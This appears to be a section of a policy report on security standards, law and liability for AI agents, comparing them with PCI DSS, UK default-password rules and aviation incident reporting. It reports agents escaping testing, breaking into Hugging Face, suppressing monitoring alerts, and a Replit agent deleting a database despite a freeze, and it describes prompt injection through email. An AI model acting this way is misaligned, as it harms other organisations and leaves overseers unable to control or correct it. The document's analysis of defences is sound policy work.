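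The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative covers agents' identity, security and how they work with other systems. Much of this work is at an early stage. NIST's output on identity so far includes two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

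The most concrete American document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which appeared in October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence", on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies advise developers to limit each agent to the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, prepare a way to stop it quickly, and expect agents to find and exploit faulty settings frequently. Many items carry a code for the matching control in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, so a security engineer can see which familiar rule applies. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as voluntary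 and as the federal government's most detailed guidance on sandboxes for testing models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published an undated brief titled *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief describes a proposal to prevent any agent from combining three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. An email agent normally has all three, but its developer could let it write only to approved addresses, so that a hidden instruction could not make it send private emails to a stranger. According to the brief, older security frameworks are still relevant to the systems around a model, but least privilege that adapts to each task is an open research problem. The Forum describes the brief as preliminary, and it sets no requirements.

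Nobody seems to have counted how many developers follow any of these documents. The closest evidence is from May 2026, five months after OWASP's agent list appeared, when Dai and colleagues surveyed 157 popular projects and found adversarial tests in only eight. They did not ask developers whether they had read the list.

Voluntary guidance can gain force when someone with authority over a company starts to use it. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's work on agents may lead to guidance that influences what customers require of their suppliers and, potentially, what supervisors expect in regulated industries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has already given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including agents. The framework covers testing, human approval, cybersecurity and outside suppliers (OCC, 2026). A bank that expects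 examiners to ask about these topics has a good reason to ask its agent supplier about them too.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act are binding, but each covers only some agents.

| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | December 2024 |
| What it covers | AI in listed high-risk uses, and general-purpose models | Software and devices with a data connection |
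| Main security duties | High-risk systems: logs, human oversight and resistance to attack. Most powerful models: adversarial testing and incident reports | Secure default settings, no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release, and security updates |
| Timing | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk duties originally due from August 2026 | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |

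A recruiter's program for screening CVs would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because hiring is one of the uses the Act lists. A programming agent usually would not, even if it could delete a company's database. The EU has moved to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial agents that people install on their computers, but it mostly excludes purely online services and open-source software that nobody sells. It therefore does not cover many of the systems that have failed so far. Where the Act does apply, it requires secure defaults, which matches the remedy that worked best against SQL injection. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

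### Payment cards: certified and still breached

In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Businesses that accept cards are bound by contract to follow it. If a business doesn't comply, the card companies can penalise its bank, which can pass the cost on to the business. From the start, PCI DSS required developers to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's and to prevent common web flaws, including SQL injection. From mid-2008 companies also had to review their public web applications for flaws or protect them with an application firewall.

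A compliance certificate does not guarantee that a company is secure. In 2008 an assessor certified Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants, as compliant when criminals were already inside its corporate network. They had used SQL injection to enter at the end of 2007, and they went on to steal about 130 million card numbers. After the theft became public, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

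Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported the same pattern over ten years of its own investigations. As evidence for the standard, this is partly circular, because investigators look for lapses after a breach, and a standard with hundreds of detailed requirements gives them many to find. Nobody looks as hard at companies that escaped a breach. Companies also lapse between assessments. Among those Verizon assessed, the share still fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019.

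PCI DSS gave managers a commercial reason to pay for secure code years before most websites had dealt with SQL injection. Its effect on breaches is unknown because no comparable group of card-handling businesses was exempt from it. The ETSI standard could have the same weakness if customers accept a certificate for it, especially since requirements such as "withstand adversarial AI attacks" are harder to check than the security of a web form.

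### How the UK banned default passwords

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other connected devices by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. Security engineers had warned about such passwords for decades. Manufacturers had little incentive to change them, because attackers used the hijacked devices against other people and the owners often noticed nothing.

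The UK government began with a voluntary code in 2018. The first of its 13 guidelines was to have no default passwords. ETSI turned the code into a specification and then a European standard, but manufacturers were slow to adopt the guidelines. Another guideline was that companies should publish a way to report vulnerabilities. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that about 10% of the manufacturers it surveyed did so in 2018, and about 27% in 2022.

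Parliament then made three of the guidelines law. Since 29 April 2024, each device must have a unique password or let its owner set one, and manufacturers must say how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The UK's AI security guidance has followed the same route so far. The ETSI standard builds on a UK government code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

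| Stage | Consumer devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| UK law in force | April 2024 | None |

At the same pace, a law based on the AI standard would take effect in late 2029. Parliament may never pass one. If it does, it will probably have to choose a few of the 72 items, as it did for devices.

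The password rule is easy to enforce, because an inspector can buy two cameras and see whether the same password opens both. But there seems to be no public survey of how many devices sold since 2024 break it. Manufacturers must supply a statement of compliance with each product, but such records can differ greatly from practice, as they did in the Copenhagen operating room. The UK case is therefore good evidence that voluntary guidance can prepare the way for a law, but there is not yet good evidence that the law solved the problem.

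### Liability and the case against OpenAI

Courts can also judge developers after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. The complaint relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

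OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made an extensive effort to understand and address the problem, and that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

California's stronger allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. If the state can prove this, its case does not depend on hindsight, which makes almost any attack look foreseeable. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

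In a negligence case, a developer would get only limited help from arguing that other labs have the same problem. In 1928 two American tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeal court still held the owner responsible in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reasoning that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A developer that ignored least privilege could face the same argument, and the new standards would help a claimant to show that the remedy was available. California's complaint does not claim negligence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness (PPC Land, 2026).

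Companies that use AI can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about refunds. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new directive that lets people claim for harm from defective software without proving negligence. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not data used for professional purposes, so a business in Jason Lemkin's position could not use it to claim for a deleted database.

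One advantage of liability over a detailed standard is that nobody has to choose the remedy in advance. Liability also puts the cost on a company that could have prevented the harm, whereas the MOVEit thefts mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the software's maker. But a lawsuit takes years, and a small start-up may be unable to pay a judgment. It is too early to credit the California suit with changing practice, and OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards before the state filed it.

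### Sharing reports of failures

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

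AI companies have no equivalent. The October practices recommend, but do not require, that developers tell affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists organised sharing of this information as future work. CERT took on a similar job for internet security within weeks of the 1988 worm.

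NIST, NSA and CISA define an AI agent incident as a significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that breaks a limit on the agent's task or on human oversight. The Replit case fits this definition because the agent ignored a freeze when it deleted a database. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an email does not fit, and neither does Meta's support assistant, which did what attackers asked. Those cases may count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, so a developer who wants to learn how agents fail will need to read reports of both kinds of incident.

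Some reporting is now compulsory. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

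Lawsuits may discourage voluntary reports. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint now cites that number. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Another company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to disclose less. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of most incidents from investigators, so voluntary openness was evidently not enough. Aviation's compromise, which protects the person who reports but not someone who causes an accident, might suit near-misses in AI testing, but it would be harder to justify for a break-in at another company.

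### Should standards come early or late?

The best argument for waiting is that a standard can keep bad advice in force. In the early 2000s NIST advised organisations to make people change their passwords regularly, and PCI DSS required a change every 90 days. People made predictable changes, such as adding 1 to the end of the old password. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, but PCI DSS did not relax its rule until 2022, and businesses had to follow it in the meantime.

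MCP's maintainers recommended automatic registration in March 2025 and deprecated it 16 months later. If a law had required it, developers might still have to use it. Even the term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, according to Frontier Model Forum. Multi-agent researchers also standardised agents' messages early, in the 1990s, and few people ever used the result.

Delaying rules also does harm. The UK took nearly eight years after Mirai to ban default passwords, though the remedy was never in doubt, and manufacturers kept selling devices with them in the meantime. Agents are spreading much faster than connected cameras did. Access control is also harder to add once thousands of other developers have built on a design without it, as MCP's users discovered.

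Regulators could resolve much of this dispute by separating settled aims from unsettled methods. "Give an agent only the permissions it needs" is unlikely to become bad advice, whereas a rule that names a registration method may be out of date in a year. But a broad aim is hard to enforce, because almost any developer can claim to meet it. The best candidates for early rules are narrow, well established and easy to test, like the ban on default passwords.

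A few rules for agents are nearly ready to become standards. An agent that builds software should not be able to delete live data while it is testing, which an inspector could check by asking it to erase everything in a trial application. An agent should not be able to edit the list of actions it may take without approval. A support assistant should not change an account's recovery address until the owner has proved their identity through a channel already on the account. None of these rules depends on solving prompt injection. A rule on how to separate instructions from data in a general-purpose agent would be premature, because researchers still disagree about how to do it.
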